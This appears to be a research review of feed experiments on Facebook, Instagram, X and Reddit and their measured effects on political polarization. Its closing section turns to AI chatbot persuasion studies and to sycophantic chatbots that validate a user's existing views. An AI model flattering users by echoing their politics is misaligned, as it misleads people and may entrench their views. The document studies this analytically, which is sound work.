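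Removing the algorithm lowered the like-minded share by 5.6 points, about a third as much as the deliberate demotion in the first experiment. If the algorithm had been the main reason for one-sided feeds, removing it should have made them much more balanced. Most of the one-sidedness seems to have come from who and what people followed, although Facebook's past recommendations may have influenced those choices.

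The chronological feed did not significantly change affective polarization, opinions on issues or political knowledge. This null result is harder to interpret than the first because the treatment changed so many things at once. Less incivility might have calmed people while more political content stirred them up, and the two effects could have canceled out. Guess similarly told the Niskanen Center that the net effect of the simultaneous changes was difficult to predict.

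### A feed without reshares

Many critics blame polarization on posts that go viral. In a companion paper, *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), researchers removed every reshared post from some Facebook users' feeds for three months.

The share of content from like-minded sources fell only from 53.7 to 51.1 percent, but people saw substantially less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on fewer partisan news stories.

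Again, there was no significant change in affective polarization, opinions on issues, trust in the media, belief that the election was legitimate, or support for political violence. People in the sample did become worse at recognizing recent news events, though the researchers were less sure that this would hold for Facebook users in general. Guess told the Niskanen Center that most of the political news in people's feeds arrives through reshares, and that more of it comes from trustworthy outlets than untrustworthy ones. Removing reshares to fight misinformation therefore removed more good information than bad.

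The time-order and reshare experiments drew participants from the same pool as the like-minded experiment. If the groups were of similar size, they could probably rule out effects somewhat above 0.1 SD, but not effects of 0.02 SD.

### No political ads

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, replaced political ads with other ads for the six weeks before the election. Their samples of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users were the largest in the project. On Facebook, some people lost all political ads, and others lost only those aimed at them using data the advertiser had supplied, such as a list of supporters.

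The average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political ads a week, and the most heavily targeted 1 percent saw 175 or more. Campaigns showed these ads mostly to their own supporters, so political ads were another source of like-minded messages. But nearly half of the presidential ads asked for donations, and only about a quarter tried to persuade people.

Removing the ads had no detectable effect on either platform. The confidence intervals ruled out effects above 0.043 SD on affective polarization, issue polarization, political knowledge and several other outcomes. The researchers also found no effect on attitudes among people likely to see the most ads. These limits on effect size are among the tightest in the project, but they apply only to removing ads while leaving the rest of the feed unchanged.

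### Weeks without Facebook or Instagram

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) tested the most drastic treatment, paying people to stop using the platform, in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform and were willing to give it up for money. A randomly chosen 27 percent got $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before Election Day. The rest got $25 to stay off it for the first week only, so the two groups were treated differently only in the last five weeks.

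Some people in the six-week group logged in anyway, but their daily use was about 83 percent lower than the control group's. The researchers reported the effect of leaving on people who left because of the payment. This is roughly the intention-to-treat effect divided by 0.83.

Leaving Facebook lowered affective polarization by an estimated 0.031 SD, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a reduction of 0.062 to almost exactly zero. Leaving Instagram lowered it by an estimated 0.030 SD, with an interval from a reduction of 0.064 to an increase of 0.003. The Facebook result was barely significant on its own, and it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes, some of which would look significant by chance.

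Even so, these estimates don't show that the effect is zero. Affective polarization in the United States has grown by an average of 0.021 SD a year since 1978, according to an estimate the researchers cite. A reduction of 0.031 SD would undo about a year and a half of that growth. The data are consistent with a reduction of almost three years' worth, but also with no effect.

For issue polarization, the intervals on both platforms ruled out effects above 0.04 SD. The researchers asked eight questions on topics such as immigration and policing, and gave people higher scores the closer their answers were to their own party's average. This score doesn't measure how extreme people's attitudes are, and it can miss a shift that everyone shares. Leaving Facebook increased issue polarization among strong Democrats and seemed to decrease it among strong Republicans, though the decrease wasn't significant.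 The researchers suggested that both groups may have moved toward Democratic positions. If so, people did change their opinions, but the effects on the average polarization score mostly canceled out.

Leaving Facebook had clearer effects on other outcomes. People who left knew 0.098 SD less about recent news and took part in politics 0.167 SD less, mainly because they posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. They may also have become slightly better at telling true stories from false ones.

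| Treatment | Participants | Length | Change in exposure | What the polarization results rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer like-minded posts | 23,377 on Facebook | Three months | Like-minded share from 53.7 to 36.2 percent | Effects of 0.12 SD or more |
| Newest posts first | Facebook and Instagram users | Three months | On Facebook, like-minded share from 53.7 to 48.1 percent; more political content, less incivility | No significant change; limit probably somewhat above 0.1 SD |
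| No reshares | Facebook users | Three months | Like-minded share from 53.7 to 51.1 percent; much less political news | No significant change; limit probably somewhat above 0.1 SD |
| No political ads | 36,906 on Facebook, 25,925 on Instagram | Six weeks | From an average of 23 ads a week on Facebook and 6 on Instagram to none | Effects above 0.043 SD |
| Leaving the platform | 19,857 on Facebook, 15,585 on Instagram | Five weeks longer than the control group | Daily use down by about 83 percent | Reductions in affective polarization above 0.062 SD (Facebook) and 0.064 SD (Instagram); changes in issue polarization above 0.04 SD |

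### From "this change did nothing" to "feeds do nothing"

*Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested* (Garcia, 2023), a commentary published alongside the first papers, interprets the results as showing the limits of changing feeds as a way to reduce polarization. This leaves open the possibility that feeds had already polarized people, since someone who learned to despise the other party during ten years on Facebook may still despise it after three months of a calmer feed.

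*Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, reports that Guess raised this problem himself and that Gentzkow thinks the platforms may have contributed to polarization in earlier years. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* reports that the researchers who ran a later experiment on X also suspect that experiments that switch an algorithm off miss lasting effects of earlier exposure. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on how long someone had been on Facebook. This is weak evidence against the idea, because someone who had recently joined Facebook in 2020 could have spent years on other platforms.

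Short experiments can establish little about slow effects. If feeds had caused all the growth in affective polarization, which averaged 0.021 SD a year, removing them for three months would prevent only about 0.005 SD of growth, far too little for any of these experiments to detect. Feeds certainly didn't cause all of it, because the growth began decades before Facebook existed, but these experiments couldn't have shown that.

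The timing may also have mattered. In the last weeks of a presidential campaign, people hear about politics from television, friends and yard signs, so a change to one feed affects only one of many influences. Allcott and Gentzkow had worked on an earlier deactivation experiment, before the 2018 midterms, that reduced issue polarization by 0.10 SD. In the 2024 paper, they and their colleagues suggested that the heavy political coverage and discussion in 2020 might explain the difference, although the two studies also asked about different issues. Still, some people had not made up their minds, since about 20 percent of the control group voted differently from how they had said they would in September.

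All the participants were adults, and most had presumably formed their party loyalties long before, so the experiments can't show how a feed affects a 15-year-old who is forming political opinions for the first time. Also, few of the people invited agreed to let researchers alter their feeds or pay them to log off. The researchers weighted their results to match Facebook and Instagram users on characteristics such as party and education, but weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences between the participants and other users.

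### How much of a person's information changed

The treatments changed people's feeds a lot, but they changed a much smaller share of everything those people heard about politics. Political posts made up about 6.9 percent of what the median Facebook user saw, and about 55 percent of those came from like-minded sources. At the control group's 267 posts a day, that is about ten like-minded political posts a day, and cutting them by a third would remove three or four. This estimate is rough because the participants used Facebook more than most people, but it makes the null result much less surprising.

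The like-minded experiment cut the share of like-minded content from 53.7% to 36.2%, a reduction of about a third. If the effect grew in proportion, removing all like-minded content could have an effect three times as large, which would raise the limit from 0.12 SD to about 0.37 SD. On its own, then, this experiment does not rule out a fairly large effect of like-minded content as a whole.

The deactivation experiment closes much of that gap, because people who left Facebook lost nearly all of its like-minded content, and their affective polarization fell by at most 0.062 SD. But they also lost cross-cutting posts, news and contact with friends, and they spent some of the time they saved on other social apps. Like-minded content could still have a large effect if these other changes raised polarization by almost as much as losing that content lowered it, but that would be quite a coincidence.

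The experiments don't show what would happen if a feed became more one-sided. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content partly because increasing it would have raised ethical concerns, and they warned that the effects of reducing and increasing it might not be symmetrical. Someone who has already heard every argument for her side may lose little certainty when a third of them disappear, while someone who has heard only a few might gain more certainty from hearing new ones. This possible asymmetry matters for chatbots because the main worry is that they add validation.

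### What happens when everyone's feed changes

An experiment that changes feeds for a few thousand people leaves the rest of the country as it was. Candidates still write posts to go viral, newspapers still choose headlines that do well on Facebook, and the participants' friends still get the ordinary feed and talk about what they see. Even participants with a chronological feed saw posts that their friends had found through the algorithm and shared.

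A simple equation makes the limitation clearer. Suppose a person's polarization is

*y* = *a* × (own feed) + *b* × (everyone's feeds),

where each feed gets a score for how divisive it is. The treatment and control groups live in the same country, so the second term is the same for both and disappears when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's. They can measure *a* but learn nothing about *b*. If Facebook changed the feed for everyone, the effect would depend on *a* + *b*.

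Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is 0.02 SD for some change in the feed and *b* is 0.10 SD, because politicians become angrier when anger spreads well. An experiment would find an effect of 0.02 SD, but making the change for the whole country would have an effect of 0.12 SD. *b* could just as well be zero or negative. The claim that social media damaged politics by changing how politicians and journalists behave is about *b*, so it is consistent with every result in the table.

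### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

The most specific objection to the project concerns what the control group saw. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to its ranking around the election, which the paper on the chronological feed did not report. Meta designed them to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible while claims of voter fraud were spreading. The control group's algorithm after Election Day was therefore different from Meta's usual one.

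Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argued that the temporary changes might explain a considerable part of that gap, so the result may not show that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation. Using a separate dataset from Meta, they found that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24 percent between Election Day and early March 2021.

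A rough calculation suggests that the emergency changes would not explain the whole gap. The algorithmic feed's share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower than the chronological feed's, or 59.1 percent of it. If the changes had cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24 percent throughout the experiment, then without them it would have been about 78 percent of the chronological feed's (59.1 divided by 0.76), a gap of about 22 percent instead of 41. The actual correction would be smaller, because 40 of the experiment's 91 days came before Election Day. But the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and Bagchi and colleagues noted that a surge in election misinformation may have hidden part of the drop.

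*Science* published an editorial about the problem but judged that the paper needed no correction, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, which reposted a Wall Street Journal report. According to the same post, Meta replied that it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions, and both Meta and its research partners said that the company had no control over the paper's conclusions. These replies address whether Meta interfered, not whether the control feed was typical. On the second question, Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged in the original paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results.

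The dispute is mainly about misinformation, but it also matters for polarization. If the emergency changes made the control group's feed calmer than usual, the comparison with a chronological feed may understate how polarizing the normal algorithm is. The like-minded experiment has a milder version of this problem, because both of its groups got the algorithmic feed and only the amount of like-minded content differed by design. The problem barely affects the ads and deactivation experiments, because their treatments ended by Election Day, when the drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured began. The deactivation result is the strongest evidence here because it largely avoids this problem and comes from the experiment that changed exposure the most.

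Facebook's feed has kept changing since 2020, so even a perfect estimate for that year's feed would be partly out of date. In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) studied more than five million posts from 40 news organizations and found that Facebook had made news less visible.

### The claims that survive

Among adult Americans who took part in the fall of 2020, changing a feed for up to three months probably moved average polarization by less than about 0.12 SD. Leaving Facebook or Instagram for five weeks lowered affective polarization by no more than about 0.065 SD. These results are strong evidence against effects as large as 0.3 SD from changes like these, but effects as small as 0.02 SD fit the data about as well as zero does.

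The experiments also show that a large change in exposure is poor evidence of a large change in attitudes. Nyhan and colleagues cut the share of content from like-minded sources by 0.77 SD, and none of their eight attitude measures moved by more than a small fraction of that. If a product is found to show people more agreement, the effect of that agreement on them still needs to be measured.

Feeds do have effects, though. Facebook kept people better informed about the news and more active in politics, and it may have made them more likely to believe some false stories. We still don't know its effects over ten years, on teenagers, or on how politicians behave, and none of these experiments deliberately gave people more material from their own side.

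## Account for the feed experiments that moved attitudes

Five field experiments, two from before 2020 and three from after, moved attitudes, whereas the 2020 experiments found that changing a feed had almost no effect on people's views. Most of the effects in the five were small, between about 0.03 and 0.12 SD, and not all were in the direction echo chamber theory predicts. None of the five found a shift in both feelings toward the parties and opinions on issues.

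### Following the other side

If one-sided feeds make people extreme, adding the other side should make them more moderate. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, tested this on 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. In late 2017 they offered a random part of the group $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without telling them in advance what it would post. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media outlets and advocacy groups on the other side.

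Republicans invited to follow the liberal account became more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale of policy views, or 0.11 SD. Democrats moved slightly to the left, but by too little to distinguish from zero. The paper also reports a much larger effect, 0.59 SD, for Republicans who answered every weekly question about the posts correctly. Only 53 people did that, and the calculation attributes the whole group's shift to them. This is right only if the posts affected nobody else, so 0.11 SD is the safer number for a forecast.

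The researchers could not say why the posts backfired. Republicans may have reacted to seeing more politics of any kind, or to hearing from political elites, who are more polarized than ordinary voters. Bail and colleagues also noted that two newer studies had failed to replicate earlier reports of backfire, which came from experiments that corrected factual errors.

*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) reports a Facebook experiment, run a few months later in early 2018, that found no backfire. Levy offered randomly chosen users subscriptions to up to four liberal news pages, such as MSNBC, or four conservative ones, such as Fox News, while a control group got no offer. He did not pay or remind anyone to read the posts. The sample had 37,492 people, of whom 17,635 answered a survey about two months later, according to slides Levy presented in 2024.

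About half the people offered pages subscribed to at least one. In the 2019 working paper, Levy reports that people offered cross-cutting pages then saw 31 extra posts from them, while people offered like-minded pages saw 67. The control group saw about 2,166 posts of all kinds in the first two weeks, so the treatment changed only a small part of the feed. Affective polarization still ended up 0.03 SD lower in the group offered cross-cutting pages than in the group offered like-minded ones, and the difference was 0.06 SD among people who subscribed. Political opinions did not move. People offered liberal pages and people offered conservative pages ended up 0.003 SD apart on an index of issues then in the news, such as the Mueller investigation.

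Most of the difference in how people felt about the parties came from those who saw more material from the other side. Levy also deliberately gave people more like-minded material, which the 2020 project never did, and it had little effect on those feelings.

He suggested that people learned the reasoning behind the other party's positions without coming to share them. Answers changed most on the question of how hard people found it to see things from each party's point of view. He also offered two explanations for why his result differed from Bail's. A news story is probably less irritating than a stream of posts from opposing politicians, and Bail's participants had a financial reason to keep reading posts they would otherwise have stopped following. Both are plausible, but neither experiment varied the type of source or the payment, so they remain guesses.

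### More and less hostility on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) varied the tone of the political posts in people's feeds rather than which political side the posts came from. Their study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, appeared in *Science* in 2025. A language model scored each political post on eight features, including hostility toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and a post counted as hostile if it showed at least four.

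In the summer of 2024, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds as they loaded. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next seven, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some people and inserted extra ones for others, and each group had its own control group. The inserted posts matched the user's politics. Before the treatment, about a third of what participants saw was political and about a tenth was hostile by this definition. The researchers had screened out people who saw very little politics, so the average X user probably sees less.

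Cutting exposure to hostile posts by 91 percent made people 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Raising exposure by 23 percent made them 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. The results are more credible because they were similar in size and opposite in direction, and because surveys placed inside the feed found much the same pattern. Almost three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

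People also reported more anger and sadness while scrolling through hostile posts, and less when those posts were removed. These differences were absent from the survey after the experiment. Warmth toward the other party did differ in that survey, but the survey took place the day after the treatment ended, so it can't show whether the change lasted a month.

### Switching X's algorithm on

In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this choice to run two experiments at once, without X's cooperation. They paid active American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, and 4,965 completed the study. The assignment switched the algorithm on for half of the roughly one quarter who had been using the chronological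 feed, and off for half of the rest.

Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 SD (interval 0.04 to 0.21). People became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points more likely to hold a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party loyalties and affective polarization did not change. Switching the algorithm off did not change any of these outcomes.

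The content of the feeds may explain why views moved to the right. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm made a conservative post about 20 percent more likely to appear and a liberal post about 3 percent more likely. Posts from political activists became 27 percent more common, and posts from news organizations 58 percent less common. These figures describe one company's algorithm during one summer, and its owner could change it at any time.

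The shift to the right seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely moved, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. If it is true, the algorithm widened the distance between the parties on these issues, which a shift shared by everyone would not have done, but it did not make either side dislike the other more.

### Five rankings on three platforms

The largest of the newer experiments began as a competition in which researchers designed feeds that might improve how people relate to one another, and judges helped choose which to test. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 9,386 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election. By the final survey in January 2025, the new feeds had been running for three to four and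 a half months on most of the platforms.

The five feeds worked differently. One moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. Another did the same and also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that contradicted party stereotypes, such as a conservative praising a Democrat. A fourth replaced them with posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The last added stories from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics, which made up as much as 15 percent of the feed.

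Together, the five feeds lowered affective polarization by 0.027 SD, with a confidence interval from about 0.003 to 0.051. The gap between people's warmth toward the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees, which on its own was just short of statistical significance. Polarization was one of ten preregistered main outcomes, and the result would not survive a strict correction for testing that many. But the estimated effects of all five feeds were in the same direction, and generalized trust in other people rose slightly. Support for partisan violence, knowledge of the news and empathy for the other party did not change. One of the empathy questions was very similar to the question whose answers changed most in Levy's study, so this result does not support his explanation.

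Participants had little exposure to the intervention. They averaged about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms in the browser where the extension worked, and it did not work on their phones. Only about half of them answered a later survey, though response rates were similar in the treatment and control groups.

### Short sessions with slanted recommendations

Not every newer experiment moved attitudes. In 2025, Liu and colleagues found in a set of experiments on YouTube recommendations that short-term exposure to a filter bubble had limited effects on polarization. These experiments test Pariser's theory more directly than most of the field studies because they deliberately made the recommendations one-sided. Stray and colleagues group them with laboratory studies on simulated platforms, whose results they call inconclusive and possibly a poor guide to real use. Like other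 short experiments, those by Liu and colleagues can't show what months of slanted videos would do.

### How much there is to explain

The newer results conflict with the 2020 ones less than they appear to, because the 2020 experiment on like-minded posts could only rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more. Levy's estimate, the Ranking Challenge's estimate and the fall in affective polarization among people who left Facebook in 2020 are all about 0.03 SD. Even Piccardi's effect of 2.11 degrees may have been too small for the like-minded experiment to detect. It is about 0.08 SD if people's ratings of the other party have an SD of about 25 degrees, which is plausible.

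| Experiment | Change to the feed | Feelings toward the parties | Opinions on issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues | A month of posts from the other side, on Twitter | Not the main outcome | Republicans 0.11 SD more conservative; no clear change among Democrats |
| Levy | News pages added, on Facebook | 0.03 SD less polarized with cross-cutting pages than with like-minded ones | No change |
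| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts cut or added for a week, on X | 2.11 degrees warmer or 2.48 degrees colder toward the other party | Not tested |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched on, on X | No change | 0.12 SD to the right |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched off, on X | No change | No change |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings, on Facebook, X and Reddit | 0.027 SD less polarized | Not a main outcome |
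| YouTube experiments | Short sessions with one-sided recommendations | Limited effects on polarization overall | Limited effects on polarization overall |
| 2020 feed changes | Fewer like-minded posts, newest posts first, or no reshares | No significant change | No significant change |

Part of the disagreement arises only because some studies, through size or luck, detected a small effect that others missed. Two results still need explaining. A week of changes to hostile posts shifted feelings at least as much as months of other treatments did, and switching on X's algorithm changed opinions while switching it off did not.

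Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* attributes the difference between its results and the null results of Meta's 2020 experiments to the algorithms. Meta's experiments added more content from the other side, but not content chosen to bridge the divide. The paper's own data don't favor this explanation. The two feeds that did little except promote bridging posts had the weakest effects of the five, at 0.011 and 0.015 SD, and neither was significant.

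### Hostile posts or agreeable ones

Perhaps posts that agree with people have little effect on their attitudes, while posts that attack the other side have more. The best evidence for this is the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, which randomly varied the hostility in people's feeds. People felt colder toward the other side when they saw more hostile like-minded posts, and warmer when they saw fewer. Levy, by contrast, added like-minded news and saw little change. In the Ranking Challenge, the feed that promoted constructive posts lowered polarization by 0.015 SD, and the version that also demoted toxic ones lowered it by 0.042 SD, but the difference between the two feeds was not statistically significant.

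Other results fit this explanation less well. The feed that added news lowered polarization by 0.044 standard deviations, the most of any feed, without removing any hostile posts. X's own algorithm showed people more posts from activists but did not change how they felt about the parties. Facebook's chronological feed cut uncivil content almost in half in 2020 with no detectable effect.

The Facebook result may be the easiest to reconcile, because incivility and partisan hostility differ. A rude comment about a referee is uncivil but has nothing to do with Republicans, and someone can politely argue that the other party should never hold office. Still, nobody has given one group hostile posts from their own side and another group the same number of friendly ones, so agreement as well as hostility could partly explain Piccardi's result. The evidence suggests that changing hostile content can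 shift feelings within a week, and that other kinds of content can shift them too.

### Switching on and switching off

If the effect of X's algorithm wore off without it, people who lost the algorithm should have moved about 0.12 SD to the left. They moved 0.017 SD to the right. The reported p-value implies an interval from roughly −0.03 to 0.06, so chance is unlikely to explain the asymmetry.

Of the people who stayed on the chronological feed, 33 percent had a negative view of Zelensky, compared with 41 percent of those newly switched to the algorithm and 41 percent of those who had used it all along. On the Trump investigations, the figures for the same three groups were 20, 25 and 23 percent. After seven weeks, newcomers seem to have reached about the same level as long-time users, as if the algorithm had most of its effect early and the effect then lasted. That would explain why removing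 the algorithm did nothing, and it would also mean that the effect doesn't keep growing for years.

The claim that the shift outlasts the algorithm is an inference from comparing two groups who had chosen different feeds beforehand. The experiment never switched the algorithm on for someone and then off again. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more frequent users of X. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such traits and the asymmetry remained, but they acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still explain it. Assigning people to seven weeks with the algorithm and then seven weeks without it would settle much of the question.

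Only some of the studies support the idea that adding content changes attitudes and removing it doesn't. The 2020 feed changes, which mostly removed content, fit this pattern, as do Bail's and Levy's experiments, which added it. But Piccardi's participants felt warmer toward the other party when hostile posts disappeared, and people who left Facebook before the 2018 midterms became less polarized on issues. The YouTube experiments added one-sided videos and found little effect.

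In Piccardi's two treatments, a 23 percent increase in hostile posts changed attitudes about as much as a 91 percent cut, so each added post may have mattered several times as much as each removed one. The estimates are too imprecise to establish this, and the added posts, unlike the removed ones, all came from the user's own side.

### Whom people follow

Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm's effect lasts because it changes whom people follow. People newly switched to the algorithm followed more conservative activists, by 0.18 SD. The share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds would be 9 percentage points higher than in the comparison group, so they would keep seeing those accounts if they later switched the algorithm off. People who lost the algorithm during the experiment kept following the accounts they already followed.

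This account explains well why a chronological feed had no political effect on Facebook in 2020, since people's friends, pages and groups stayed the same. It also explains why leaving a platform might do more than changing its feed, because someone who leaves stops seeing the accounts they follow. It is less able to explain the experiment on like-minded sources, which demoted friends and pages people had chosen and still had no detectable effect.

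Feelings can also change without new follows. Piccardi's extension and the Ranking Challenge's rearranged posts without adding any subscriptions. Levy's participants did gain new subscriptions, and the effect on the slant of the news they saw faded by only about 30 percent over six weeks, yet their opinions did not change. The change in follows on X is well documented, but its role in preserving opinions remains a guess. A simpler explanation is that people who have formed a view of Zelensky keep it without reminders.

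### How much politics there was to change

Changing a feed that contains little politics can only slightly change how much political content people see. Political posts made up about 7 percent of what Facebook users saw in 2020, against about a third in Piccardi's sample and nearly half in Gauthier's. This difference fits the broad pattern that the clearest attitude shifts all came from Twitter or X. It may also explain why removing incivility had a larger effect on X than on Facebook.

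Levy's experiment is the main exception, since a few dozen Facebook posts changed feelings slightly. The Ranking Challenge offers a weak test. Among people who had not used X before the treatment, the effect was 0.015 SD and no longer significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that it was smaller than the effect on all participants. Stray and colleagues planned a better test, comparing people by how much political content they saw at the start, but have not yet published it. The amount of politics in a feed is a plausible explanation, but nobody has yet isolated its effect.

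The kind of opinion may also matter. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalty is too rigid to change in a few weeks, while views on current events are easier to change. Levy also asked about current events and found no change in people's views, though his treatment changed much less of the feed.

### Putting the effects on one scale

Researchers often translate these effects into years of rising polarization, which makes them sound larger and more comparable than they are. Stray and colleagues equate their 1.5 degrees with about two and a half years, based on a long-run rise of 0.6 degrees a year. Levy cites a rise of 3.83 degrees over two decades, and at that rate 1.5 degrees would equal almost eight years. The 2020 deactivation paper estimates a rise of 0.021 SD a year, which would make the team's overall effect of 0.027 SD equal to about 15 months.

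The effects in degrees aren't directly comparable either. Piccardi's 2.1 degrees measures warmth toward the other party alone, while the Ranking Challenge's 1.5 and Levy's 0.96 measure the gap in warmth toward the two parties. Levy's figure is also only for people who subscribed, and the effect for everyone who got an offer was 0.58. The Ranking Challenge team sees the start of a replicable pattern in the three results. All three studies found that a better feed can reduce hostility a little, but their estimates of how much don't match closely.

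Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted one of their rankings for everyone. The ranking would reach people's phones, less polarized users would share calmer posts, and politicians and journalists might adapt to it. These arguments are reasonable, but the experiment could not test them. A company would also have to accept a slightly worse user experience, which people in the treatment groups rated 0.038 SD lower. Time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell by about 22 and 12 seconds.

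## Decide which findings carry over to a conversation

In most of the feed experiments that found an effect, it was between about 0.03 and 0.12 SD. That range doesn't carry over directly to chatbots, because talking to one differs from scrolling past posts in several important ways. One conversation with an AI can change an opinion more than weeks of a different feed did. However, the experiments that show this used chatbots that argued for an assigned position, often one the user opposed, whereas a sycophantic chatbot argues for what the user already thinks.

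### A conversation can move views further than a post

The largest test comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement of that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They could stop after two turns and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

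Other participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model. Talking with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading its message, a difference of 2.94 points. For GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52 percent, or 3.60 points. These figures imply that the messages moved people by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. If the answers had a plausible SD of 25 to 30 points, the immediate effect was 0.33 to 0.4 SD and the effect a month later was 0.12 to 0.17 SD.

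Much of the gap between these numbers and the feed results comes from what the researchers asked. Hackenburg and colleagues asked about the exact statement the chatbot had just defended, while the feed experiments asked about parties and issues that a person's feed might hardly have mentioned. Comparing the conversation with the written message avoids this problem, and the conversation was about one and a half times as effective, not ten times. The conversation also took longer than reading the 200-word message, so some of its advantage may come from the amount of material. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, though a small experiment could easily miss a 3-point difference.

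*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change people's views of political candidates. About 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Afterwards, the two groups were 2.9 points apart on a scale from 0 to 100. The same kind of experiment produced gaps of 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. Because the chatbots moved the two groups in opposite directions, the average shift in one direction was about half of each gap.

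In standard deviations (SD), the American effect is similar in size to a feed effect. The 2.9-point difference is only about 0.07 SD, because most people firmly supported one candidate and the ratings therefore had an SD of around 40 points. The Canadian and Polish gaps are a little over a quarter of an SD. The effect was far larger on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics. Among 193 people without extreme views on the measure, those who heard the case for it ended up 22.7 points more favorable than those who heard the case against it. People probably had less settled opinions about psychedelics than about Trump.

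Vargiu and Nai's commentary on both studies, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), puts the usual effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of vote choice. But Nature Asia (2025) points out that Lin's participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and people seldom sit through such a conversation outside experiments. The models were also older than today's. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested newer AI against elite debaters, including four world champions, and found the AI more persuasive.

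### When the chatbot already agrees

Some participants in Lin's persuasion experiments talked to a chatbot that supported their own candidate, which is close to a sycophantic conversation. Accounts of the effect differ. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* emphasizes movement toward the less preferred candidate, while Smithsonian Magazine reports that an agreeing chatbot further strengthened people's initial attitudes. According to Lin and colleagues, the chatbots changed candidate preferences mostly among participants who opposed the candidate the chatbot supported.

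The pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 2.6 points out of 100, and the pro-Harris chatbot raised Harris supporters' by 2.4 points. Neither had a detectable effect on turnout among the other side's supporters. In Canada, neither chatbot significantly raised turnout among its own side as a whole. The American result suggests that agreement may make people more ready to act on a view without changing the view much.

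Opponents moved more partly because they had more room to move on the scale, and they had probably heard fewer of the arguments. In the British experiments too, people who initially disagreed moved 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for all participants. So 10 points isn't a sound estimate of the effect of a chatbot that agrees with its user.

### How a conversation differs from a feed

A feed can only rank what somebody has already posted. The woman from the earlier sections won't see a post defending rent control for a town like hers unless somebody has written one, but a chatbot can write that defense in seconds. Batista and Griffiths (2026) draw this contrast between filtering existing content and generating it on demand in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. A chatbot's potential effect is larger because it can always produce more supporting material.

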